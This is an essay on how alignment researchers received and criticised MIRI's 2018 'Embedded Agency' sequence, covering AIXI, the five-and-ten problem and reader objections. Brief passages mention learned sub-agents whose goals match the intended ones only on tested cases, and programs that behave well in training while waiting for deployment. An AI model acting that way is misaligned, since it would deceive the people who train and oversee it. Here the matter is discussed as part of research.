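# How alignment researchers received and criticised the 2018 "Embedded Agency" sequence

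## What the 2018 sequence said

In October and November 2018, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published "Embedded Agency", an illustrated series of posts on the theory of rational action. Standard theories of rational choice describe a decision-maker who stands outside the world and acts on it through fixed channels. People, animals and computers are instead what Garrabrant and Demski call embedded agents, which are part of their environment, smaller than it, and made of the same material. They argue that the standard theories fail for embedded agents, and that nobody yet knows what should replace them.

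MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the danger advanced AI may pose to human survival. Much of its early technical work was in agent foundations, mathematical and philosophical research on what rational agents are and how people could make them trustworthy. MIRI dates its focus on this work from 2013, so the programme was already about five years old when the sequence explained it. By 2017 MIRI had moved its main effort to more engineering-heavy research on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), and it has since made policy and communications its top priority.

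The posts appeared on two connected websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. LessWrong is a discussion forum on reasoning and AI founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also founded MIRI. The AI Alignment Forum is for alignment researchers and had 50 to 100 members at its start. Its posts also appear on LessWrong, where anyone can reply. According to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry, the Alignment Forum replaced an older Agent Foundations Forum and officially launched on 29 October 2018. The first "Embedded Agency" post went up the same day, and MIRI (2018) presented the sequence as an introduction to its research. Two sequences on other approaches accompanied the launch. Paul Christiano's "Iterated Amplification" was about building a capable system by splitting hard problems among many copies of a weaker one, and Rohin Shah's "Value Learning" was about inferring what humans want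 from what they do. The forum's current *Welcome and FAQ* still lists "Embedded Agency" first in its reading list for newcomers.

### Alexei, Emmy and AIXI

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), the paper version of the series, begins with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He can only see the game through the screen and affect it through the controller, so for him the game is a function that takes in button presses and puts out pixels. He is clever enough to hold every game he might be playing in his head, and is uncertain only about which one he is in. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can affect his brain.

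Emmy is playing real life. Her choice is itself a fact about the world, and she will choose only once, so she has no function into which she can feed different actions to compare the results. She is smaller than the world and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. She can improve herself, so she has to ask whether the improved Emmy will still want what she wants now. She is also made of parts, some of which may come to work against her.

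Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating these four difficulties as independent. Emmy can improve herself only because she has parts to change. A world much larger than she is may also contain copies of her, which makes it unclear where her output ends and the rest of the world begins.

Alexei has a mathematical counterpart in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. At each step *k*, with *m* as the last step that counts, AIXI takes the action

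$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a computer program that is a complete hypothesis about the environment. The universal computer *U* runs *q* on the agent's actions, and *q* counts only if it outputs exactly the observations *o* and rewards *r* being considered. Its weight is 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program one bit longer counts half as much. AIXI multiplies these weights by the total reward from now until step *m*. It then works backwards from step *m*, summing over everything the environment might return and picking the best action at each step. Finally, it performs the first action of the resulting plan.

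Emmy can have almost none of this. The actions enter the formula as inputs to *q*, which fixes the channel between agent and world before any reasoning starts. AIXI must also consider every program, including programs that describe whole universes, so it has to be bigger than anything it thinks about. Every environment it considers is computable, but no program can calculate AIXI's own choices exactly, so AIXI is missing from its own list of hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like AIXI and Alexei dualistic, meaning they stand outside their environment and interact with it only through set inputs and outputs.

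The difference in size affects what anyone can prove. A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses and updates their probabilities as evidence comes in. Many guarantees for this kind of learning require a "grain of truth", meaning that the true environment is among the hypotheses. AIXI does not need this condition for prediction, because it does worse than any given computable predictor by at most a bounded amount, but the existing optimality results for its actions do assume the condition. An agent too small to hold even one complete hypothesis about its world cannot meet it in the ordinary way.

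This diagnosis has held up well, and AIXI is still a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents it as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence. Hutter accepts the charge of dualism. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls the original AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" and uses the same comparison with a person playing a video game. It also reviews attempts at repair. One is reflective AIXI, in which MIRI researchers gave the agent and its environments access to a special oracle. This puts both on the same level of computability, so the agent can appear in its own hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), a Google paper co-authored by Hutter, goes further. Its agents predict their own actions together with everything else in the universe, and it proves that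 the grain of truth holds for them. But these agents are still idealised, and Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI's assumption of unlimited computation a serious limitation. The repairs show how an agent might include itself in its picture of the world, but they do little about the problem of Emmy being smaller than that world.

### The four subproblems

Demski and Garrabrant split the subject into four subproblems, and each got a post of its own.

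"Embedded Agency" uses "decision theory" to mean the problem of how an embedded agent can choose at all. The usual method takes a function from actions to rewards and picks the action with the highest reward. An embedded agent such as Emmy has no such function, so she needs action counterfactuals, which are judgements about what would follow if she took an action she does not take. The main illustration is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that reasons about itself takes five dollars instead of ten. Choosing is harder still when Emmy has a copy. If two Emmys run the same code, have had the same experiences and face the same choice, they will make the same decision, and it is unclear whether each should reason as if she were controlling one robot or both.

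The problem of embedded world-models is how an agent can represent a world too big to fit in its head. The agent has to learn without a complete hypothesis to start from. It also cannot work out everything that follows from its beliefs, so it needs a way to be uncertain about logic as well as facts. People moving a chair do not think about its atoms, but both "chair" and "collection of atoms" are correct descriptions, and an agent has to know when to switch between them. It also has to know what to do with its goals if it cares about chairs and its best theory of the world turns out not to include them.

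Robust delegation concerns an agent that hands its goals to a more capable successor, which may be a machine it builds or its own later self. The agent must trust a successor whose behaviour it cannot predict, while the successor has to serve goals that it can see are confused. A driver about to visit a new city does a mild version of this when she plans the route but leaves the individual steps to her later self. The general problem is hard partly because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measures once someone optimises for it. If the successor's statement of the goal is slightly wrong, it may pursue the error as hard as the goal.

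Subsystem alignment is the same worry applied within a single agent, whose parts might not work for the whole. A system that builds houses might assign the staircase to a sub-agent. If that sub-agent cares only about stairs, it has no reason to avoid damaging the rest of the house. A careful designer could perhaps avoid this mistake, but Demski and Garrabrant worry more about sub-agents that nobody meant to create. A search through a rich enough space of programs for one that performs well may find a program that is itself pursuing some goal, and that goal may match the intended one only on the cases the search checked.

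"Embedded Agency" argues that its four problems are all views of one thing. An embedded agent's future self is part of its environment, so building a trustworthy successor and keeping its own goals stable over time are essentially the same task. Goodhart's law is also connected to decision theory. Someone who carries an umbrella to make it rain has mistaken a correlation for a cause, and avoiding that error requires sound counterfactuals. These links are real, but they connect closely related problems and don't prove that one theory would solve all four.

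### Versions, and what was new

According to LessWrong's *Embedded Agency* page, the six posts came out every two days from 29 October to 8 November 2018, in this order: "Embedded Agents", "Decision Theory", "Embedded World-Models", "Robust Delegation", "Subsystem Alignment", and a short closing post, "Embedded Curiosities". The illustrated posts are hand-drawn and very condensed. A longer version in ordinary text appeared on LessWrong on 15 November, and a paper that MIRI describes on its *Embedded Agency* page as "lightly rewritten" followed in February 2019.

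In August 2020 Demski and Garrabrant substantially revised every version, and Demski wrote most of the new material. The announcement, *Updates and additions to "Embedded Agency"*, quotes Demski's reason, which was that in many places the old text had gestured at an idea without really explaining it. Some of the changes matter for judging the early critics, who were responding to a less detailed text. The 2018 version gave only a few sentences each to ε-exploration, a method in which the agent occasionally takes a random action to learn what it does, and to problems involving copies and predictors. Both got full sections in 2020. The 2018 version had also called Bayesian estimation "the end of the story" for the mildest form of Goodhart's law, where the measure is merely noisy. The revision dropped that claim and explained that such estimates often take too much computation and can be trusted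 only if the truth was among the initial hypotheses. It also added a comparison with royal succession to the part on delegation, and a section on programs that behave well in training while they wait for deployment.

Few of the problems were new in 2018. When a reader asked what share of the alignment problem embedded agency represents, Garrabrant replied that it was basically a refactoring of agent foundations, using a programmer's word for reorganising code without changing what it does. In the paper, Demski and Garrabrant also call their research directions largely a refactoring of the technical agenda that Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein had written for MIRI. That agenda listed things it would be useful to understand about aligning AI, whereas the sequence presents the old problems as ways into "a central mystery about how the universe works". They say the two lists overlap because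 both came from asking which aspects of real-world optimisation seemed most confusing.

If the problems were mostly old, the sequence's main addition was the claim that they form a single subject, so that progress on one should help with the rest. This is easily confused with two other claims, and readers went on to accept or reject the three separately. One is that the problems are real, meaning that existing theories of rational agency fail for agents inside their world, and not only because computers are slow. The other is that solving the problems matters for building aligned AI. A logician could find the puzzles about self-knowledge genuine and still doubt that they have a common source with the problem of a sub-agent obsessed with stairs. Even an engineer who accepted the common source could expect to build safe machines without a theory of it.

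The sequence supports the three claims very unevenly. Demski and Garrabrant spend nearly all of it on the problems and the connections between them, and mainly give their opinion on why the problems matter for AI. They think developers who build powerful systems using confused basic concepts would be in a bad position, and that the field is unlikely to clear up the confusion by default while it pursues more capable systems. They add that the arguments over whether AI needs such insights are long, and that they have not tried to go through them.

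## Praise for the presentation and for the map of open problems

Readers on LessWrong praised "Embedded Agency" mostly for its clear explanations. They liked the drawings and having one name for a scattered set of problems, and several said they now understood MIRI's research for the first time. Comments often combine these reactions, which are evidence of different things. A reader can enjoy the drawings without learning much from them, or finally understand a research programme and decide it will fail.

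### The drawings

A LessWrong moderator added the illustrated opening post to the site's curated recommendations and wrote that the sequence might be a personal favourite of the past year. The moderator thought the post combined solid theory with practical lessons about reasoning, like Yudkowsky's early LessWrong essays. They also found it very accessible for something so technical, and it reminded them of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's playful 1979 book about self-reference in mathematics, art and minds.

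Other readers also praised the format. One found the text beautifully condensed and the handwriting inviting, but complained that the page took longer to load than to read, and the site's team then compressed the images. Another commented under *Embedded Agents*, the opening post, that they had used the sequence as research for a novel and could follow it easily without a technical background. A third reader nominated the post for the 2018 Review, partly because so few people on the site experimented with presentation. The other reason was that the post laid out the intuitions behind formal work, which this reader did not know well enough to figure them out alone.

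The full-text version offers a rough check on how much the drawings mattered, because it presents the same material as ordinary prose. Moderators curated it too. The curation notice called the content important for both human reasoning and AI alignment, and praised the text for concentrating on explanation without trying to persuade the reader of a conclusion. It also suggested that the closing post's approach of looking for fundamental confusions and studying them would suit psychology and economics. The full text scored nearly as well as the illustrated opening, with 201 points according to LessWrong's *Embedded Agency* topic page, against 222 in the site's list of 2018 posts. The drawings probably still brought in readers who would never have started a 54-minute essay.

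### One name for scattered problems

MIRI had earlier called the subject "naturalized agency". According to a comment from MIRI's side, computer scientists kept asking what "naturalized" meant, and the answer was always "embedded", so MIRI changed the name. The new name confused one reader slightly, who asked whether the idea was related to embodied cognition, the view in philosophy of mind that having a particular kind of body shapes how a creature thinks. The reply was that the problems don't require a body, because they arise even for a program that has no robot body but runs on physical hardware.

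Readers found the grouping as useful as the name. One wrote that it was very helpful to have all four topics named and bundled together, and another liked how the colour scheme connected the bullet points of MIRI's older research agenda. The most specific account came from a reader who had followed LessWrong's arguments about decision theory. Many of these arguments concern puzzles like Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor puts a million dollars in one box only if it expects the player not to take a second box containing a thousand dollars. People on the site had proposed several new decision theories to handle such cases. This reader had seen the puzzles and the theories as separate items, and now saw that the puzzles all arise because the agent is part of its environment. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the environment contains something that can predict the player.

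One reviewer, whose comment also appears on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Embedded Agents*, described the sequence as the first writing on alignment that seemed to address the right questions, and called it a list of everything researchers must figure out to "understand agents as well as we understand refrigerators". Demski and Garrabrant themselves use the four difficulties to organise the subject, but do not argue that the list is complete.

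Another reader had made the sequence's terms basic to their thinking about AI safety, especially for explaining why problems involving several interacting agents are poorly specified. Researchers began using the vocabulary almost at once. By mid-November 2018, David Manheim had published a post on what happens when each agent must model others that are also modelling it. He argued that game theory handles this situation only by assuming perfectly rational players, whereas real agents have to work with imperfect models of each other. Rohin Shah summarised the post in the same issue of the Alignment Newsletter that covered the end of the sequence.

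These comments are good evidence that the grouping helps people think, but none of the readers tried to show that progress on one problem would help with another.

### Understanding MIRI for the first time

MIRI had a reputation for being hard to follow, and many of the readers who praised the sequence seem relieved to understand it. One nominated *Embedded Agents* with a single line, saying they actually had some understanding of MIRI's agent foundations work. Another said that the sequence was the first time MIRI's research had made sense, and would have preferred to nominate the full text. A third called the post the friendliest explanation of MIRI's agenda then available. This was a real achievement for a programme about five years old, though it also suggests that the earlier papers had communicated poorly.

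A comment under the full text is more interesting because it came from a reader who had long complained about MIRI's epistemology, meaning its assumptions about knowledge and evidence. Praise from such a critic carries more weight than praise from an admirer. The reader was impressed, especially by the material on embedded agents, and concluded that MIRI's researchers were less confused about some of these issues than they had seemed. The reader would still have framed several points differently, but now had far less to complain about. The reader thought better of the researchers but did not predict that their programme would succeed.

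Rohin Shah is the best-documented case of a reader whose views shifted. He was then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, researching how AI systems could learn what people want. In *Alignment Newsletter 31* (2018), he strongly recommended the opening post and barely summarised it, because he thought it was already a good summary. He also told subscribers to treat every post in the forum's three launch sequences as a highlight. This did not single out "Embedded Agency", since he was compiling one of the three himself. He headed his comments on the decision theory and world-model posts with a warning that he had not thought about those topics much.

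Shah said more in April 2019, when Lucas Perry interviewed him for the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)*. He began by saying that he would rather just refer listeners to the sequence, since he could not explain the subject nearly as well. He then went through the four subproblems by the colours Demski and Garrabrant had given them: red for decision theory, yellow for world-models, blue for delegation and green for subsystems. In one of his own examples, a person is "bigger" than tic-tac-toe and can work out every possible game in advance, but no one can hold an exact model of an Earth that contains them. He added that the set of available actions is also unclear, since typing on a new laptop could count as a new action or just as a new use of the same fingers.

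When Perry asked where all this left them, Shah said his main takeaway was that he now agreed much more strongly with MIRI that "we are confused about how intelligence works". He meant that nobody knows how anything manages to achieve a wide range of goals, which is roughly the usual definition of intelligence and one he was not disputing. After reading the sequence, he thought there were many more conceptual problems that almost no one apart from MIRI had begun to work on. Before that, people might have thought that classical results were slowly supplying an answer. Those results include the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which proves that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising expected utility, and the proof that free information never makes an ideal decision-maker worse off on average. When Perry pointed out that humans are embedded agents and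 still build good models of the world, Shah agreed and said that we don't know how we do it.

Shah said the sequence had made him more confident in a specific claim, that existing theories leave out something important about agents inside their world. That is stronger evidence than a reader's enjoyment. He did not say that MIRI would find the missing theory. In November he had written that he was less sure than MIRI that a clean theory existed, although he supported research driven by curiosity and did not want everyone at MIRI to switch to applied alignment work. In the interview he added that MIRI is "notoriously hard to understand", and that he might have missed or misunderstood some of its progress. So part of his agreement was deference to people who had thought about the subject for longer.

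### A prize, a vote and a book

The sequence first received formal recognition when Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev, in *Announcement: AI alignment prize round 4 winners*, awarded it one of two first prizes of 7,500 dollars for alignment work from the second half of 2018. The other went to Alexander Turner, for a method of discouraging AI systems from having large side effects. Paul Christiano, whose own approach to alignment was quite different, funded the prize, so MIRI's circle was not rewarding itself. But participation had been falling. This round drew only ten entries, and the organisers closed the prize after it. Several commenters thought the prize had mostly gone to people who would have done the work anyway. The award shows that the judges thought "Embedded Agency" was among the best of a small field.

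The 2018 Review was a larger test and came after more time for reflection. LessWrong's team wanted to know which posts still looked good a year later, so in late 2019 it asked users to nominate, review and then vote on posts. Each voter had 500 points, and strong votes used up many more points than weak ones, roughly in proportion to the square of their strength. *2018 Review*, the January 2020 announcement of the results, ranked "Embedded Agents" first out of 75 posts, 20 of which were about AI. LessWrong later paid Demski and Garrabrant 200 dollars each.

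Only 59 of the 430 eligible voters took part, and the median post received 17 votes, so one determined voter could matter a lot. One person used 465 of their 500 points to cast a vote of minus 30 on "Realism about Rationality", Richard Ngo's essay questioning whether rationality has a simple general theory. The organisers estimated that a change of 10 to 15 in a post's score could move it about ten places.

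The organisers also made two mistakes. For half of the voting period, the ballot listed the posts with the fewest nominations first, and those posts drew 15 to 30 per cent more voters. The software also gave people some free negative votes, which the team partly corrected afterwards. The organisers still thought it very unlikely that the posts at the top would have finished much lower, and nothing in the data contradicts this, so the first place reliably reflects what these voters thought.

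It is harder to tell how representative the voters were. LessWrong's founder also founded MIRI, and the voters liked MIRI's writing. They ranked Yudkowsky's "The Rocket Alignment Problem" second. It is a fictional dialogue that defends MIRI's style of research by comparing it to working out the physics of spaceflight before building a rocket. Yudkowsky, Demski and Garrabrant wrote at least five of the ten highest-placed posts about AI. But the voters did not simply follow MIRI's opinions. A post by Christiano arguing against the sudden leap in AI capabilities that Yudkowsky expected came fourth, and a post by Shah attacking a common argument that advanced AI will pursue goals came twelfth.

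Voters also seem to have liked Demski's drawings. His hand-drawn post "An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated", about a technical problem in assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, was the only post in the vote that received no negative votes. "Embedded Agents", also hand-drawn, received at least one but still came first. The drawn format clearly did not hurt the posts with this audience, and it may have earned them a fair number of points.

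The vote led to a printed collection, *A Map that Reflects the Territory*. Ben Pace, in *The LessWrong 2018 Book is Available for Pre-order* (2020), described it as a set of five pocket-sized books with 41 of the top-voted essays, chosen from more than 2,000 posts. "Embedded Agents" is in the fifth book, *Alignment*, whose introduction advises newcomers to read the essays like letters between scientists in someone else's field and promises hand-drawn cartoons for the most abstract ideas.

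The community's first-place ranking and the place in the book both went to the opening post alone. That post introduces Alexei and Emmy and lists the open problems, but most of the detailed arguments come later, in the posts on each subproblem. Some reviewers said they had the whole sequence in mind, but a reader could vote for the opening post without having checked the proof that a self-reasoning agent might take five dollars instead of ten.

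### A standard reference

"Embedded Agency" became the usual place to send people who asked about the subject. LessWrong's *Embedded Agency* topic page calls it the "canonical explanation" of the idea, but adds that embedded agency is not a fully formalised research agenda. MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, introduces Demski as best known for the sequence.

Between October 2018 and February 2025, about 70 later posts and comments on LessWrong and its sister forums linked to *Embedded Agents*. That total overstates the post's intellectual influence, because it includes ten issues of Shah's newsletter, notices of online talks, a meetup announcement and the results of the 2018 Review itself, but it also includes research on the sequence's questions. In 2020 Garrabrant introduced Cartesian frames, a mathematical way to describe the different possible boundaries between an agent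 and its environment. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, wrote "Embedded Agency via Abstraction" and "Humans Are Embedded Agents Too" in 2019, and was still linking to the post in a research plan at the end of 2023. Few forum posts stay in use for that long, but most of the people using this one were already on the forums where it first appeared.

The sequence's reach into universities is harder to measure. The computer science bibliography dblp lists the paper version as a preprint. The subject does appear in academic work. Meulemans and colleagues have a section on AIXI's failure to model embedded agency. It illustrates the missing grain of truth with two AIXIs in one world, neither of which can consider a world that contains the other.

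Wyeth and Hutter test the most direct fix, in which AIXI predicts its own actions and observations together. They write that researchers had usually assumed this would fail, but nobody had proved it. Their own results are mixed. This work supports the claim that the problems are real, but it is much weaker evidence of the sequence's influence, because mathematicians were already studying AIXI's place in its own world before 2018.

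In January 2019, three months after the launch, Adrià Garriga Alonso gave a talk called "Embedded Agency" in Cambridge University's engineering department. The abstract called the theory of embedded agency key to some problems in AI safety, but only according to "some views".

By early 2023, a widely used introductory course on alignment also offered agent foundations as a topic. According to *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, it was an alternative to governance, the default topic for the seventh week, and had about 100 minutes of material. One set of course notes, *Week 7: Agent Foundations, AI Governance*, follows the sequence almost point by point, from the four ways Emmy differs from Alexei to the four subproblems. The organisers evidently thought newcomers should be able to learn about these problems, but did not think everyone needed to.

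Richard Ngo, who had questioned whether rationality has a simple general theory, compiled the readings for the *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*. The curriculum was meant to introduce the field's main research directions, and he could include a direction without expecting it to succeed.

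## Objections to particular arguments in the text

Many readers who liked the sequence still disputed individual steps in it, mostly in comments under the posts. Rohin Shah gave his opinions on the four subproblems in his newsletter. Some of the longest technical arguments were about the five-and-ten problem, which involves the sequence's most surprising claim.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. Demski and Garrabrant describe a simple program for this agent, *A*, which has access to its own source code and to the code of its universe, *U*. The universe pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*", where *x* and *y* can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater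 than *y*, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

This looks safe, because the ten really does pay ten. But consider the following statement, *P*, that taking the five yields five and taking the ten yields nothing:

$$P:\quad (A=5\rightarrow U=5)\ \wedge\ (A=10\rightarrow U=0)$$

Suppose that *P* has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it, compares 5 with 0, and takes the five. It gets five, so the first half of *P* is true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the ten, and in standard logic an "if" statement with a false first part is true whatever follows. So a proof of *P* would make *P* true.

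The agent can carry out this reasoning itself, since it has both programs. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, does the rest. If a formal system can prove that a proof of *P* would make *P* true, then the system can prove *P*. With □ standing for "it is provable that", this is

$$\Box(\Box P\rightarrow P)\rightarrow\Box P$$

The condition holds here, so *P* has a proof, and an agent that searches long enough will find it and take the five dollars. The agent can also prove that taking the ten pays ten, but this makes no difference because its program only acts on proofs that favour the five. More thinking doesn't help either, and the agent never collects the evidence that would correct it because it never takes the ten.

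Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, and they admit they cheated slightly by making the ten the default. An agent could instead use the first proof it finds about both payoffs and take whichever bill looks better. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the ten, because the genuine proof is very short. But someone could rewrite the universe's code to be harder to predict without changing what it does. The genuine proof would then get longer while the spurious one would hardly grow, so the agent would find the spurious one first.

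One reader, tenthkrige, commented under *Decision Theory* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) that the step from Löb's theorem to the bad choice was the hardest part of the post to follow. Others followed the step but saw no problem. Konstantin Surkov pointed out that people also reason about their own actions and take the ten without difficulty, and asked what about this could not be formalised. Demski replied that someone who knows they will take the ten might have absurd beliefs about taking the five, such as that they would have to be blind. These beliefs are harmless because the person takes the ten anyway. A formal agent can have equally absurd beliefs about taking the ten, and then it takes the five. The August 2020 revision added a passage that closely follows this reply.

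Another reader objected that the program never tries to maximise its money, so its failure to do so is unsurprising. Demski answered that an agent is still supposed to do well, and that someone had once seriously proposed a similar design. The usual fix is to make the agent look for the provable outcome with the highest payoff, although Demski thought this did badly on a related puzzle. The problem also disappears if the agent ignores what it knows about its own code and reasons only about its environment, but this restores the boundary between agent and world that the sequence is meant to avoid. Demski and Garrabrant use the example to show that nobody has a good account of what it means for an action to have consequences, even when the choice is between two bills. They do not expect future machines to run into trouble by inferring their own actions.

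A commenter under the full text suggested using relevance logic, in which a false statement does not imply everything, which might make *P* unprovable. This would block one step of the argument, but switching to a weaker logic would not prevent a similar failure that occurs in agents that reason with probabilities. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes this failure for logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market among simulated traders. A trader can bet heavily that some action would turn out badly. If the agent then avoids the action, the bet is never settled, so the trader keeps its money and can repeat the bet in the next round.

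### Uncertainty about one's own code

Several readers thought a little uncertainty would solve the problem. One called it dogmatic for Emmy to be certain of her own source code, and argued that without this certainty she would have a reason to keep looking until she found that taking the ten would get her ten. Uncertainty does fix one technical difficulty. A Bayesian agent usually values an action by working out what is likely given that it takes the action. If it is certain it won't take the ten, this calculation divides zero by zero, but if it gives taking the ten even a small probability, the calculation has an answer.

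"Embedded Agency" had already replied that the answer need not be sensible. An agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces a five-and-ten problem can make the usual mistake within that 95 per cent. Demski and Garrabrant also imagine an agent that almost always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly, because it would be insane by then, so it keeps turning left.

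For example, suppose the agent's program picks the five-dollar bill over the ten, but once in a thousand times its hardware fails, which makes it take the ten and does 20 dollars' worth of damage. The agent then ends up with 10 − 20 = −10 dollars whenever it takes the ten, and 5 dollars whenever it takes the five. Although these figures are accurate, an agent that relies on them will keep choosing the five and never discover that choosing the ten with working hardware would earn it 10 dollars.

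Now suppose the program had picked the ten from the start. Failures would make the agent take the five and end up with 5 − 20 = −15 dollars, so it would keep choosing the ten. Either way, the agent keeps its initial choice, and uncertainty does not help it select the better one. But if the failures did no damage, an agent that began with the five would see that its accidental tens paid 10 dollars, and it would switch. The objection therefore succeeds when accidents resemble deliberate choices, which is not guaranteed.

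An agent could avoid relying on accidents by deliberately trying each action now and then (ε-exploration). This works only if the agent cannot predict when it is about to explore. Otherwise, it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing from them about its normal choices. The main example in the revised text is an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. Stealing once at random might be profitable, because the interviewer cannot foresee it and may not think a single anomaly is worth punishing. But an applicant whose normal policy was to steal would not get the job. The applicant would therefore learn the wrong lesson about stealing from random thefts.

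Gurkenglas, another LessWrong user, proposed a more careful version of the uncertainty objection. The agent gives every action at least an infinitesimal probability ε, which is greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. This prevents division by zero, though in practice the agent never takes the unlikely action. Gurkenglas calculated that *P* would then no longer make itself true. An agent that believed *P* would choose the five and expect 5 − 5ε dollars, but would actually get 5 + 5ε.

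Garrabrant replied that this was a form of exploration. The agent needs a private source of random bits and a guarantee that those bits affect nothing else in the world, and this guarantee separates the agent from its environment in advance. Garrabrant granted that an agent with true randomness could follow causal decision theory, the standard theory in which an agent judges actions only by what they cause.

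Garrabrant then gave the agent a twin that runs the same code and faces the same choice, and added a checker that pays both nothing if they choose differently. The agent can prove that the two will match, which makes the ten look good. By Löb's theorem it can also prove that its twin takes the five, which makes the ten look worthless. Gurkenglas had not said what the agent should do with conflicting proofs, so Garrabrant assumed it would fall back on the five. The twin does the same, so it takes the five, as the agent had proved. Gurkenglas answered that the twins could not prove they would match, because each had its own random bit, and Garrabrant did not reply. The exchange shows that an agent with an independent source of randomness can solve the five-and-ten problem, but not how an agent inside the world could be sure of having one.

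Another fix from the thread was the "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it will take one action takes another instead. If such an agent is consistent, it can never prove in advance what it will do, so it can prove the true payoffs of both bills. Garrabrant warned that the rule was developed for systems that prove everything that follows from what they have already proved. A system that doesn't do this might prove "I take the five and 1 + 1 = 2" without proving "I take the five", and the rule could then fail to block the spurious proof.

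A reader called Shmi doubted that the sequence's treatment of the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent chooses between $5 and $10, was needed. Shmi argued that an agent that knows it will take the $10 can stop there, and that if it wants to consider taking the $5, it should imagine a slightly different agent. Garrabrant asked how it would do that. Vladimir Nesov added that an agent can respond to a prediction about itself by doing something else, as the chicken rule requires. Shmi still thought that an agent whose self-analysis could be wrong just needed a better method. A better method would remove mistaken predictions, but the agent would still need a way to value the option it doesn't take.

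### Causal models

Shah suggested that people handle counterfactuals by building causal models of parts of the world, especially of their own actions. People can easily answer "what if I took the ten?", but nobody knows how to answer "what if 2 + 2 = 3?". They disagree about what would happen if drugs were legal, partly because it is unclear whether to imagine a change in public opinion too. Shah thought such disagreements were about which causal model is right, so he was pessimistic about finding a single "correct" kind of counterfactual. He guessed that people end up with similar models because they prefer simple ones and the world gives them plenty of evidence. A commenter under the full text similarly complained that the sequence did not treat Emmy as an agent with a causal model and did not cite Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of causation.

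Causal models handle the five-and-ten problem. The agent treats its choice as freely set, ignores what it knows about why it would choose either option, and works out the payoff. *A Possible Resolution to Spurious Counterfactuals* later proposed a similar fix. One commenter agreed that it worked in this case but said it was basically causal decision theory, and so might not work for other problems that MIRI's proof-based theories were meant to solve.

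Shah acknowledged that his approach had the same weakness and would struggle with most of the decision problems in the sequence, such as Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a predictor has already filled two boxes based on which it expects a person to take, so on an ordinary causal model, taking both always adds a thousand dollars. But if the predictor is right 99 times out of 100, people who take both boxes average 11,000 dollars and people who take one average 990,000. Many philosophers still defend taking both. Shah was not sure whether the weakness mattered. He could imagine causal models explaining how to make good decisions in our universe, but he did not think they explained good decisions in general.

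This is the best alternative any critic offered, and the 2020 revision did not address it directly. According to its new section on problems like Newcomb's, these arise whenever the world contains something that behaves like the agent, such as a copy or a good enough simulation. Software is easy to copy, so these cases may be less unusual for an AI system than they sound.

### Learning without the true hypothesis

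Shah was more worried about world-models. According to the opening post, Emmy, the embedded agent, is too small for Bayesian reasoning, which the post describes as starting with a large collection of possible environments and ruling them out. One reader objected that this describes Solomonoff induction, the method behind AIXI, which considers every possible computer program. Someone estimating how often a coin lands heads is also a Bayesian, but has only one number to learn. Another reader added that a hypothesis can be useful without matching reality perfectly.

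Demski and Garrabrant accept part of this objection, because a limit like the one on AIXI's prediction errors applies to any Bayesian learner. If the learner gave its best hypothesis a starting probability of 1 in 1,024, its total loss is at most 10 bits more than that hypothesis's. But if the truth is not among its hypotheses, the learner's beliefs may swing back and forth forever, and it may misjudge averages, hidden quantities and causes.

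These failures don't depend on Solomonoff induction and can occur with a simple coin. Suppose a learner is sure that a coin lands heads either 70 or 30 per cent of the time, when in fact the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 70 per cent hypothesis by 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same amount. When heads are six ahead, the learner is more than 99 per cent sure of the 70 per cent hypothesis, and when tails are six ahead, it is just as sure of the 30 per cent one. The lead will keep moving back and forth between these two points as the tosses continue, so the learner never settles on either hypothesis.

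The reader was therefore right that the wording was faulty but wrong about the source of the fault. MIRI's *September 2020 Newsletter* quotes a more careful version of the claim from Demski's essay "Radical Probabilism". In general, Bayesians need the grain of truth for their beliefs to converge, but special starting assumptions can guarantee convergence for restricted kinds of observation, as when estimating a coin's bias. The 2020 revision expanded the discussion of learning and logical uncertainty but kept the sentence that had prompted the complaint.

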